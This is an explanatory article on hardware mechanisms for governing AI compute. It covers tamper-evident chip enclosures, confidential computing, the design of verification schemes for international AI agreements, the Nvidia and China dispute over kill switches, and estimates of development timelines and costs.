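If full encryption proved too expensive, the devices could authenticate only a random selection of the data blocks they exchange. If they checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 300 blocks would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping notice. An attacker who altered only one block would escape notice 99 per cent of the time, and could still read the data. The method might therefore help to verify a large training run, but it would not protect the weights.

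### Confidential computing

Some of these electronics are already on sale. Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on somebody else's machine without the operator being able to read or change it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe an identity key built into the accelerator, firmware that must carry Nvidia's signature, and encryption on the PCIe link. They say the encryption protects against physical attacks on the link, which includes tapping the wires between chips. Tapping those wires is much easier than probing inside a chip.

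In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia has since removed much of the size limit. Its current product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, describes protection across all 72 accelerators of the newer Vera Rubin rack, at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. The page says this protection keeps out whoever runs the infrastructure, but makes no claim about resistance to physical tampering. Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that defeat confidential computing on server processors by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

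Confidential computing can show that a particular program ran on a particular machine, but even a physically secure version would not enforce a rule, because the owner could switch the feature off or run a forbidden program the next day. The chip would therefore also need something like an operating licence.

Trust is another difficulty. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, a software module on the host computer, is open source. Parts of its account are therefore speculative. A cloud customer may trust Nvidia's account of how the hardware behaves, but a rival government probably would not.

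Petrie and Aarne still see a use for confidential computing in domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. The firms EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were already using it to produce signed records of how a model was trained. In an international agreement, it could serve as a stopgap alongside seals and intelligence work.

### From "unclear" to "can likely"

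In August 2024, the interim report by Petrie and colleagues called it "unclear" whether states could defeat the best enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely" do so. They cite no new test of an enclosure, and both reports rely on public literature, so the change is best read as a more cautious judgement of much the same evidence.

The original plan required no inspections and no register of the devices' owners and locations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* judges key parts of that plan infeasible, at least at first, and calls occasional physical inspections "likely a practical necessity" for early versions. Inspectors need a register, so the devices can no longer be anonymous.

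Aarne and Petrie say a register would be unnecessary only if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips blocked every violation, and nobody could have a worrying number of chips without the mechanism. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when governments first rely on flexHEG.

The case for starting with tamper evidence is fairly strong if inspectors have to visit anyway, because they can then make use of a broken seal. Tamper evidence also avoids the hazards of a destructive response, and a false alarm leads to a visit instead of a ruined accelerator. Other records can support the seals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log when it is switched on and off, because an attacker would probably want to switch it off to work on it, and the owner would have to explain the gap. If an owner reports chips as lost, the issuer can refuse to renew those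 chips' licences, which makes a false report of loss less useful.

Tamper evidence would also take modest work. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to ten person-years to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to accelerators. Their estimates for the electronics and software add up to at least 50 person-years, including 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor and about 20 for a way to describe and check what the accelerators compute. Most of the planned effort would therefore go into defending against attacks that an enclosure cannot stop.

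This order of work leaves treaty enforcement for later. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure against openly hostile states could become a separate project if a promising one emerges, and that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether one is possible. In the meantime, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a makeshift response in which the device wipes its memory and perhaps the code it needs to start. Like a PUF enclosure, this would do little to stop a state that obtained a copy of the code.

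### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne argue that flexHEG is secure enough if most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gained by breaking it. This is plausible for a company under domestic regulation. The company would have to tamper with many devices, any of its employees might reveal it, and a court could impose a penalty much larger than the gain.

The argument is weaker for states, and the report's historical example does not support it. Petrie and Aarne say that impromptu inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations less attractive, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. American and British experts first visited Soviet sites in 1991, nearly twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. This suggests that a state may cheat on a large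 scale for a long time if it thinks nobody will check.

Aarne and Petrie give a more careful argument in a simple model of two rival powers that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats, the other finds out and an unrestricted race begins. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as

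W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps p close to one half by revealing the cheating before the cheat has built up much of a lead. In this model, it can therefore be enough to sustain the agreement, even between great powers.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, p must stay below 0.56, so even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. Annual inspections would then probably be too slow, and the agreement would need almost continuous attestations. In the model, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the limit in the original example falls from 0.74 to 0.61. The model also assumes that cheating is always discovered eventually, which a state with a secret method of opening the housings would hope to prevent.

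The model also gives a reason to be wary of automatic enforcement. If an agreement only verifies compliance, each side can stop complying as soon as it catches the other cheating. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the enclosures can unlock its own accelerators while its rival's remain restricted, and the rival may need months to catch up. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that it reduces the dangers that led to it. They make an exception for a case where a state could do irreversible damage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, but they did not find that plausible in 2025.

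## 2025 to 2026: objections from verification researchers and chip makers

Aarne and Petrie concluded that an AI agreement would probably be more stable if chips helped verify it than if they enforced it. Most researchers who studied verification in 2025 and 2026 also gave the self-disabling accelerator a small role. They doubted it could withstand tampering by a state, and some pointed out that a rival government had no good way to check what was inside it. Several proposed putting the monitoring equipment outside the accelerator and relying on inspectors to protect it. Nvidia opposed remote disabling altogether and called it a security risk.

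### Protection still untested on AI chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues based on a 2024 workshop, is the most favourable of these studies to enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues use the three adversarial contexts from the CNAS report and ask for protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. They call hardware tamper-proof only if breaking it is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if breaking it is too expensive for only some of them. The same housing could therefore be tamper-proof against a company but only tamper-resistant against a state.

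Verification researchers wanted strong evidence that the hardware was secure before any regulator relied on it, and little such evidence existed. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and often combines several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues recommended testing existing protections on high-performance chips and extending the upper levels of FIPS 140 to cover such chips. The tests may be difficult without the chip designers' help, so the group suggested starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure.

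Attacks are also getting cheaper. Prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams, and these tools will remain available because chip factories need similar equipment to find defects. A housing that is too expensive to open when it is new may become affordable to open later. O'Gara and colleagues hope that regular replacement will help, since an accelerator lasts about three years and each new generation can fix the flaws of the last. That depends on the owner continuing to buy new chips, so it does not address a state that leaves an agreement and keeps its old ones.

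Their analysis also weakens an assumption behind many enclosure proposals, that cheating requires opening thousands of devices. Developers often train copies of a model on separate groups of accelerators, each with different data, and regularly average the updates. If a rule limits cluster size, an owner could run several clusters of the permitted size and tamper with only the few devices needed to carry the averages between them. At the hypothetical price of 50,000 dollars a housing, opening 20 devices would cost one million dollars, compared with 800 million for all 16,000. If every accelerator checked its own licence, the owner would have to defeat the check on each one.

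### Chips that a rival cannot inspect

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker is a state determined to hide a violation involving thousands of AI chips over several months. They describe six ways to detect the violation: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These are largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to evade the others.

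Features inside the chip give the clearest view of what it computes, but Baker and colleagues think current ones are unlikely to be secure enough. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

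One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. Petrie and Aarne found that nobody had publicly broken the four Level 4 devices on sale. Both claims may be true, because Baker and colleagues also use "hardware security module" for a security region inside a chip, and the Intel component they give as an example is not a sealed card. The expert's remark is therefore better evidence against security features in chips than against enclosures.

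The scheme requires secure boot that is at least tamper-evident; stronger protection is welcome but optional. Its main use for self-locking accelerators is to make a hidden cluster useless to the state that owns it. Inspectors would still have to find the chip factories and any older clusters first. Sealed servers could do the same job, as could tracking chips from factory to destruction.

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a chip could contain a hidden backdoor, a problem that a stronger housing would not solve. They too were concerned with agreements between states, including states that use AI for military secrets. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so a government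 could take dozens of samples apart and still not know whether the next chip contained a backdoor. Watching the chips being made would avoid this problem, but the companies and their home governments would resist showing a rival their manufacturing methods.

Chips made with older methods can be simple enough to inspect. They are too slow to compete as AI accelerators, but monitoring equipment often doesn't need the latest technology. This is the main reason Harack and colleagues favour monitoring from outside the accelerator. FlexHEG uses a separate guarantee processor for similar reasons, and Baker and colleagues classify flexHEG as an off-chip approach.

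Harack and colleagues keep the enclosure but would use it mostly to control and record what crosses its walls. They suggest enclosing a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together, and monitoring the traffic at its gateway. The accelerators inside can then be old ones that neither side trusts. For armed forces that want to hide their computers, they suggest a small data centre in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect it before its owner moved it to a secret location, and sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

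Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the container idea is highly speculative. An inspecting state might, for instance, set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's location from exactly when its sensors reacted. But the idea shows how an enclosure can respond to a suspected breach without destroying anything. A false alarm would mean a journey and an inspection for the owner.

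Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares flexHEG with a later design by Petrie that locks the chip without a housing, using thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator. Each block checks the licence and stops the circuits it controls when the permitted use runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip. However, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to include defences against voltage and side-channel attacks, and nothing surrounds the blocks to keep probes away. The design also puts the mechanism back inside a chip that a rival cannot inspect.

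### Monitored links and a shared data centre

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that many of the ideal technical solutions for verifying agreements between states were not yet feasible. They argued that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. By the same logic, a state that lets inspectors in more often can make do with a weaker enclosure.

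Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that combines inspections with recordings of network traffic. It does not require any security features in the accelerators. With the recomputation that Baker and colleagues propose, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the owner's data centre and install recording devices on the links into and out of each pod. Cameras and other sensors watch for new cables or altered equipment.
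2. When data crosses a link, the device saves a copy for the owner. It also computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties the owner to that exact data without revealing it, and sends this string to the other side.
3. The owner declares what work each pod did and sends the saved data, in encrypted form, to a small data centre in a neutral country. Both sides have checked this building and continue to monitor it.
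4. Computers there compare the data with the commitments. If the owner has substituted a harmless record, the two do not match.
5. As in Shavit's scheme, the computers rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work. They also test the model or its training data against the agreed rule.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building, and the computers delete the data.

In Baker and colleagues' version of the shared building, the inspecting side supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The side whose secrets are at risk controls everything that leaves, including data storage and radio signals. Harack and colleagues add that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if somebody attacked the building. Self-destruction is easier to accept here because it would destroy copies rather than the owner's working accelerators.

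The devices record traffic at the edge of a pod because there is far too much traffic inside it to record. At the H100's 900 gigabytes a second each, 72 accelerators could exchange up to 65 terabytes a second, or about 5.6 exabytes (5.6 billion gigabytes) a day. Baker and colleagues would record a random sample where saving everything is impractical. Either way, an owner could try to run extra work that leaves little trace in the recorded traffic.

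Power meters and other sensors are supposed to reveal when some of the accelerators are secretly doing something else, because the declared work will seem unusually slow or use more power than it should. But at the speed Shavit assumed, an owner of 16,000 H100s who diverted just 5 per cent of their capacity could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, two and a half times the forbidden run in Shavit's example. To notice, inspectors would have to know to within a few per cent how fast the declared work should run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the problems that still need research.

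The scheme also works poorly for a model that uses the internet or other outside tools, because data can then enter and leave while it runs. Harack and colleagues say this might create unsolvable problems. This limitation matters more now that AI systems often work as agents. Even where all traffic passes through a recorder, an owner could hide information in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like harmless noise.

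The recording devices also need protection. Baker and colleagues would put them in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect a random sample. Recorders are easier to seal than accelerators. They do no AI training, so they should produce much less heat, and a false alarm would not ruin an expensive chip. They are also closer in size and purpose to the cryptographic cards already on sale, although their owners might still want the seals to fail.

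Harack and colleagues would have an inspector supervise repairs to prevent tampering. In the old V100 cluster, the number of devices replaced in a year was 6.25 per cent of the number of accelerators. At that rate, a site with 16,000 accelerators would need about 1,000 supervised repairs a year, or nearly three a day. A resident inspector could probably supervise that many, but occasional visits would not be enough.

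A state that openly leaves the agreement can remove the recorders and keep its accelerators. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could discourage leaving by gradually moving some of their computing power to neutral countries. A state that then broke the agreement would lose access to those machines. This would take the place of self-disablement, so states would not need to put a destructive device in every housing. But the state would still have the accelerators it had kept at home, and the host country could seize the rest.

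### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Ansari argues that the right standard for governance hardware is "tamper-evident assurance", comparable to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The argument starts from three tiers of attacker:

- Commercial actors mostly attack software, for example by changing the firmware, exploiting a flaw in the licence check or disguising their work. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop much of this.
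- Well-resourced groups outside government can add selected physical attacks, such as recovering keys from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage.
- States can edit circuits with focused ion beams, probe the wiring and reverse-engineer whole chips.

Ansari does not think even a state could afford to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger. The hardware should therefore make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. A state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

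The claim about cost is plausible for editing circuits but less so for opening housings, where a practised team could repeat the same steps. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for AI data centres. Moving a chip to a new board is much easier than defeating a good enclosure, but the rebuilding shows that people will modify AI hardware in bulk if it is profitable. An owner who needs only a few altered devices to connect several clusters would not have to work in bulk.

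Inspectors of nuclear sites and of AI data centres would also see different things. Ansari points out some of the differences in this table.

| Task | Nuclear material | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Find what a state has not declared | Radiation can reveal material at a border, and samples can pick up traces around a site | Chips emit no such signal, but a large data centre may show up through its heat and power use |
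| Count what it has declared | Track the material through each facility | Check serial numbers against a register |
| Detect tampering | Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras, although some ways of stealing a key leave no mark |
| Learn what the state did | Measure how enriched the uranium is | Read logs or repeat the computation, because the chip itself looks the same afterwards |
| Contain the result of cheating | Material has to be moved physically | Anyone with a copy of the model can copy it again |

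The fourth row is the most important for enclosures. Enrichment changes the uranium, so inspectors can measure it directly, but an accelerator that has trained a forbidden model is physically no different from one that has not. An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the housing, so inspectors must still rely on the electronics inside to have kept an accurate log.

How much access a state must grant depends on what the inspectors want to know. Harack and colleagues note that most ways of making hardware tamper-evident do not have to expose the owner's secrets. An inspector can examine a seal without learning anything about the model, and the owner's staff can accompany the inspector. Baker and colleagues say host countries have done this for decades in nuclear arms control. Inspectors who want to verify the computation need much more access. The state must let them check the network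 and supervise repairs, and must send its models and data to a building it does not fully control. Inspectors looking for backdoors would also want to watch the chip factories. A state might therefore accept seals long before it accepts the other measures needed to make them informative.

The IAEA works with the consent of states and has no power to shut down their reactors remotely. The comparison therefore supports tamper evidence for states that want others to believe they are keeping an agreement. It does not support self-disablement, yet Ansari also lists hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms of a treaty. Tamper evidence alone would not protect an off-switch from a state that no longer cared about being caught.

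Harack and colleagues mention permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. But the state that owns the weapon installs the lock and controls the codes, whereas a party other than the owner would have some of that control over a governed accelerator.

### Backdoors and kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about its H20 AI chip. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator justified the meeting by saying US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The quoted statement does not name the experts or offer any technical evidence.

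Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The statement also had an American audience, because a US lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restrict when they can start up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes Nvidia as calling such controls "permanent flaws" and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia prefers secure software features that the user controls, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

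Outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial, for the reasons Harack and colleagues give about advanced chips, and the company has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers. Its security argument is still serious, because a single key that could disable every accelerator would be an extremely attractive target. Baker and colleagues agree that hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. A destructive tamper response would have the same problem, since a hidden fault in its sensors or wiring would remain in every device until somebody replaced it.

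The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent. O'Gara and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s, and that it let government agencies listen to encrypted calls if they could show they had the authority. People objected to the loss of privacy and to weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used.

The flexHEG documents offer several replies, but these assume that rival countries will design and approve the system together. To prevent spying, the documents propose that a device send no report until its owner has reviewed it. This is a strong answer because the owner controls the network cable and can keep the devices off the internet, so the owner doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's promise that they send no data back. The remaining risk is that a report contains hidden data, perhaps in the last digits of its numbers, so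 the format should leave as little room for this as possible.

FlexHEG addresses the fear of remote destruction by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor. The owner cannot open the housing to confirm this without setting off the response, so the safeguard depends on an open design and on examiners taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If a manufacturer hid a remote trigger in half of a large batch, a random sample of ten devices would miss it about once in 1,000 batches (0.5¹⁰), provided the examiners could recognise the trigger. Sampling works well against this kind of sabotage because a trigger in only a few devices would do little to shut down a country's computing.

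An open design gives owners much less assurance about the accelerator itself. Auditors could study the guarantee processor and the enclosure, but the accelerator's design would remain a trade secret, and a hidden circuit could stop the chip regardless of the enclosure. The owner has to trust the manufacturer not to have included one. The same is true of any advanced chip bought from abroad, but a seal makes it harder for owners to examine the hardware themselves.

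An operating licence can work as a kill switch without any backdoor, because the issuer only has to stop renewing it. Keeping the devices offline doesn't prevent this, since the licence still expires. Requiring several governments to approve changes makes abuse by one of them harder. FlexHEG also includes a baseline ruleset that later updates cannot revoke. The owner could then rely on the uses it allows, and auditors could confirm this in the openly designed processor. But the baseline protects only those uses. If it covered running existing models but not training new ones, the other governments could still stop all training.

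Baker and colleagues suggest a licence that does not give the other side a veto. A small, known group of the owner's chips would issue the licences, and inspectors would monitor all communication with that group. The inspectors would learn how many licences the owner had issued, but they could not withhold any. Someone might still sabotage the issuing chips, so they propose keeping spares in secure places. This answers the kill-switch objection more directly than the flexHEG proposals do, but it gives up enforcement.

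None of this helps much with export controls that one government imposes on another country's buyers. Under the CNAS plan, the licence is meant to let the United States stop a smuggled chip from working. A Chinese buyer would be right to call it a kill switch, and inspecting an open design would only confirm that.

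## 2024 to December 2026: promised dates and what was built

The self-disabling accelerator was still a proposal in 2025, when Nvidia and China's cyber regulator clashed over kill switches. Its supporters had published several estimates of how long the hardware would take to build. Most of these are measured from the start of work, so a projected date can pass simply because nobody started. The last column of the table uses the month of publication as the assumed start.

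| Source | What would be ready | Who has to start | Time needed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | On-chip mechanisms with adequate physical security | Leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years | July 2025 to January 2028 |
| FlexHEG memo, August 2024 | Prototypes | A consolidated research effort | About 16 months | End of 2025 |
| Petrie and colleagues, August 2024 | Manufacture at scale (a design constraint) | Not specified | 2 to 4 years, ideally less | August 2026 to August 2028 |
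| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators | An outside research team | 1 to 3 years | April 2026 to April 2028 |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG through retrofits or firmware, if integration is easy | An outside research programme | 2 to 4 years | April 2027 to April 2029 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Integrated hardware in all leading designs | Accelerator manufacturers | 1 to 4 years | April 2026 to April 2029 |
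| Petrie and Aarne | Integrated hardware replaces older chips at the frontier | Accelerator manufacturers | 3.7 to 7.9 years | End of 2028 to early 2033 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Large-scale deployment (a goal) | Not specified | Not specified | 2027 |

CNAS expected on-chip mechanisms to take months to develop and deploy in the most optimistic case, and years in the most likely one. A simple licence in firmware might be ready within months. The longer estimate in the table is for physical security.

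Only the memo's date had clearly passed by December 2026. That date was conditional on a consolidated research effort, but the memo offered no money for one. Interested teams could send a one- or two-page outline with a timetable and a rough budget, and according to the memo, funders were expected to open calls for proposals soon. The memo rated its candidate mechanisms from 2 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use. The research effort was supposed to bring every mechanism to at least 7, which usually means a prototype demonstrated in its working environment.

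### Integrated hardware and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030. AI developers might still use that hardware after 2030, even if the most powerful systems came several years later. If a mechanism arrived after the construction boom, many accelerators would already be installed without protection.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for integrated hardware, manufacturers might need one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs. Once a new generation is on sale, developers would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to buy enough of the new chips that the old ones no longer matter for frontier development. This second figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. Adding the two ranges gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers actively start.

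The replacement time depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year. If every new chip carried the mechanism from the first day and nobody retired an old one, the unprotected share of the total after t years would be

1 / 2.3ᵗ.

The unprotected share would fall to about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, reaching 11 per cent would take about 5.5 years. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen their estimate, and they doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI computing would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

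For protected chips to replace the old ones by the end of 2027, manufacturers would have had to start by April 2024 on the fastest estimate, a year before Petrie and Aarne published it, or by early 2020 on the slowest. If they started in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between August 2030 and late 2034.

The 2027 goal is somewhat less demanding than this, since it requires only that hardware be ready to deploy on a large scale. A manufacturer that started in April 2025 would have had two years and eight months to meet it. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change to an Nvidia design takes about three years to reach the market, which would have meant a release in 2028.

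Old chips also still work after frontier developers replace them. The four million H100s in the cost example from Baker and colleagues would be enough for 250 clusters of the size that trained Llama 3. After a few years, a rule about the largest models could perhaps exclude these chips, but a rule about models of Llama 3's size would still have to cover them, as would a treaty meant to prevent a state from assembling a hidden cluster.

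### The case for retrofitting

Retrofits avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne also wanted flexHEG to work at short notice with different types of accelerator, in case countries agreed on a treaty without having spent years preparing the hardware together.

They consider the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network, to be the most promising part for an outside team to modify. It sits on the data path, can often read the accelerator's memory directly, and is replaceable. Amazon already fits its own controllers in its NVL72 systems. A guarantee processor built into such a controller could observe and block traffic between racks.

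However, the NVLink traffic among the 72 accelerators inside a rack does not pass through these controllers. The guarantee processor would have to get information about that traffic by reading the accelerators' memory. Those readings could be falsified, which Petrie and Aarne list as a problem to study. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and methods for configuring clusters, which would be costly to replace.

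Less important components would be easier to change. The guarantee processor could go into a plug-in module that manages the server, or into one of the eight storage drive slots in an NVL72 tray, if one is free. Neither location is on the main data path, so the owner could more easily feed the processor false readings.

Someone would still have to visit the installed machines. Four million H100s, at eight per server, would fill 500,000 servers. If a team could seal and register ten servers a day (an invented rate), 200 teams would need about 250 working days. That would add roughly a year, much less time than replacing the chips would take, but owners would have to declare every server and let the teams in.

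### People and money

The two to ten person-years of work on the tamper-evident enclosure only partly explain the one to three years in the schedule, since five people could do ten person-years of work in two years. The team would also have to study how data centres maintain their machines, and then test the enclosure. The one to three years are also partly a target, since Petrie and Aarne advise the team to rely as little as possible on unproven technology so that it can meet them.

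The complete programme would cost 10 to 100 million dollars. It consists of four projects, which teams could largely pursue in parallel:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network controllers | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of what the accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Automatic checking of rules | 14 or more |

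These add up to about 52 person-years at the low end and 92 at the high end, or more if research on sophisticated rules continues. The enclosure accounts for only 4 to 11 per cent of the work. At an assumed 300,000 dollars per person-year, the labour would cost roughly 16 to 28 million dollars. A budget near 100 million would leave much of the money for making test chips, buying accelerators and paying outside attackers.

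Even 100 million dollars is only about a fifth of the price of 16,000 H100s, which cost 480 million dollars at 30,000 dollars each. But the estimate covers only tamper evidence, and Petrie and Aarne give no budget for an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state.

They call ease of integration the main uncertainty in the schedule. If integration goes well, they expect deployment within two to four years. If not, flexHEG would have to wait until accelerator designers build it into new products, and the longer estimate would apply. To reduce this uncertainty, they suggest measuring exactly when instructions change the accelerator's memory and studying maintenance.

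### Is time running out?

In April 2026, Ansari argued that governments are running out of time to introduce hardware governance. A few companies, led by TSMC and followed by Samsung and Intel, make nearly all advanced chips, so governments can require a new mechanism by pressuring a few firms in a few countries. China is investing heavily in its own production, and once many independent factories make capable chips, no small group of governments could insist on the mechanism.

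Ansari compares this with the development time. Citing the CNAS report, Ansari adds four years for widespread deployment to the report's estimate of 18 months to four years for development. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, close to the upper part of the range from Petrie and Aarne. If chip firms had started in January 2024, deployment would become widespread between July 2029 and January 2032. A start in December 2026 would move that to between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

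The argument also depends on when the period ends, and Ansari does not give a date. The studies Ansari cites disagree about China's progress. According to one, Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas, while according to another, Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. If independence is decades away, even the slowest schedule is fast enough, but if it is five years away, most schedules for built-in hardware are too slow.

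How much this matters depends on who would impose the mechanism. The United States can put licences in exported chips only while foreign buyers need American designs, so Chinese competition could weaken the CNAS plan. FlexHEG's treaty version assumes that rival countries will agree to the hardware and help design it, in which case China could fit it to its own chips. More factories would make inspection harder but would not rule out an agreement. Tamper-evident seals depend even less on who made the chip, although inspectors still have to find it.

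Ansari is also concerned about distributed training. Start-ups had already trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. If this approach keeps up with the frontier, large training runs may become difficult to detect, which Ansari thinks could happen within a decade. A licence on every chip would still work, but inspections that depend on finding large data centres would lose much of their value, and so would fixed sets.

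### The flexHEG demonstrators

FlexHEG's proponents describe two demonstrators in their reports. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They wanted to give other researchers something to improve and to make discussions with interested groups more concrete. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all of flexHEG's security requirements.

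The unit was far from a data-centre accelerator, since an H100 alone costs about six times as much. Its price is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished product. If the parts other than the AI processor cost 2,500 dollars, they would add about 8 per cent to the price of an H100. Those parts would cost much less if made in large numbers, but an enclosure would add its own cost.

By April 2025 there was also a prototype that took high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. Its monitoring component sits outside the accelerator, so it is a simple example of a retrofit. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware and can help distinguish types of work, but they are weaker evidence by themselves. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, and found no published study of how often power-based detection raises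 false alarms.

| Demonstrator | Enclosure | Outside attack | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf unit, 2024 | None described | None reported | Not given |
| Power-measuring prototype, by April 2025 | None described | None reported | Not given |

Both demonstrators therefore concern the monitoring electronics. They provide no evidence that a housing could keep out a determined owner or let a thousand watts of heat escape. An owner could attack the power-measuring prototype by altering the sensor or its wiring, the kind of tampering an enclosure would have to prevent.

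ARIA's documented role was mainly in design. Its staff helped with the 2024 interim report, and the agency commissioned the three-part 2025 study that includes the report by Petrie and Aarne. Dalrymple's team had expected a demonstration on an existing Nvidia processor. This would test whether the guarantee processor can monitor and control a real accelerator, but it would leave physical security for later.

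Other groups tested the enclosure's parts separately. Staat and colleagues tested detection using radio, and trials presented at BSides Las Vegas tested destruction by detonation. A working self-disabling enclosure would have to combine the two and keep both reliable for years beside a hot accelerator.

In April 2026, Ansari rated flexHEG "requires R&D", meaning that the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. That rating corresponds to readiness levels 2 to 3, while the memo's target was level 7 or above by the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because the memo graded separate components, some of which are well established, whereas Ansari graded the complete system. Ansari also relied on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

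A company or government laboratory could be further ahead without having published anything. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of private US government projects with more advanced physical defences. Such secret hardware might protect a government's own models but would be little use in a treaty, because the other side would have to examine the design before trusting it.

*AI Chip Enclosures*, an undated and unsigned plan for a start-up, proposes to wrap AI chips in a layer containing a physically unclonable function. It compares the product to the seismometers that made it possible to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. The plan asks for advice, money and staff, but does not report having built anything. It claims a large potential market without naming a customer.

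### AMD's sensing layer

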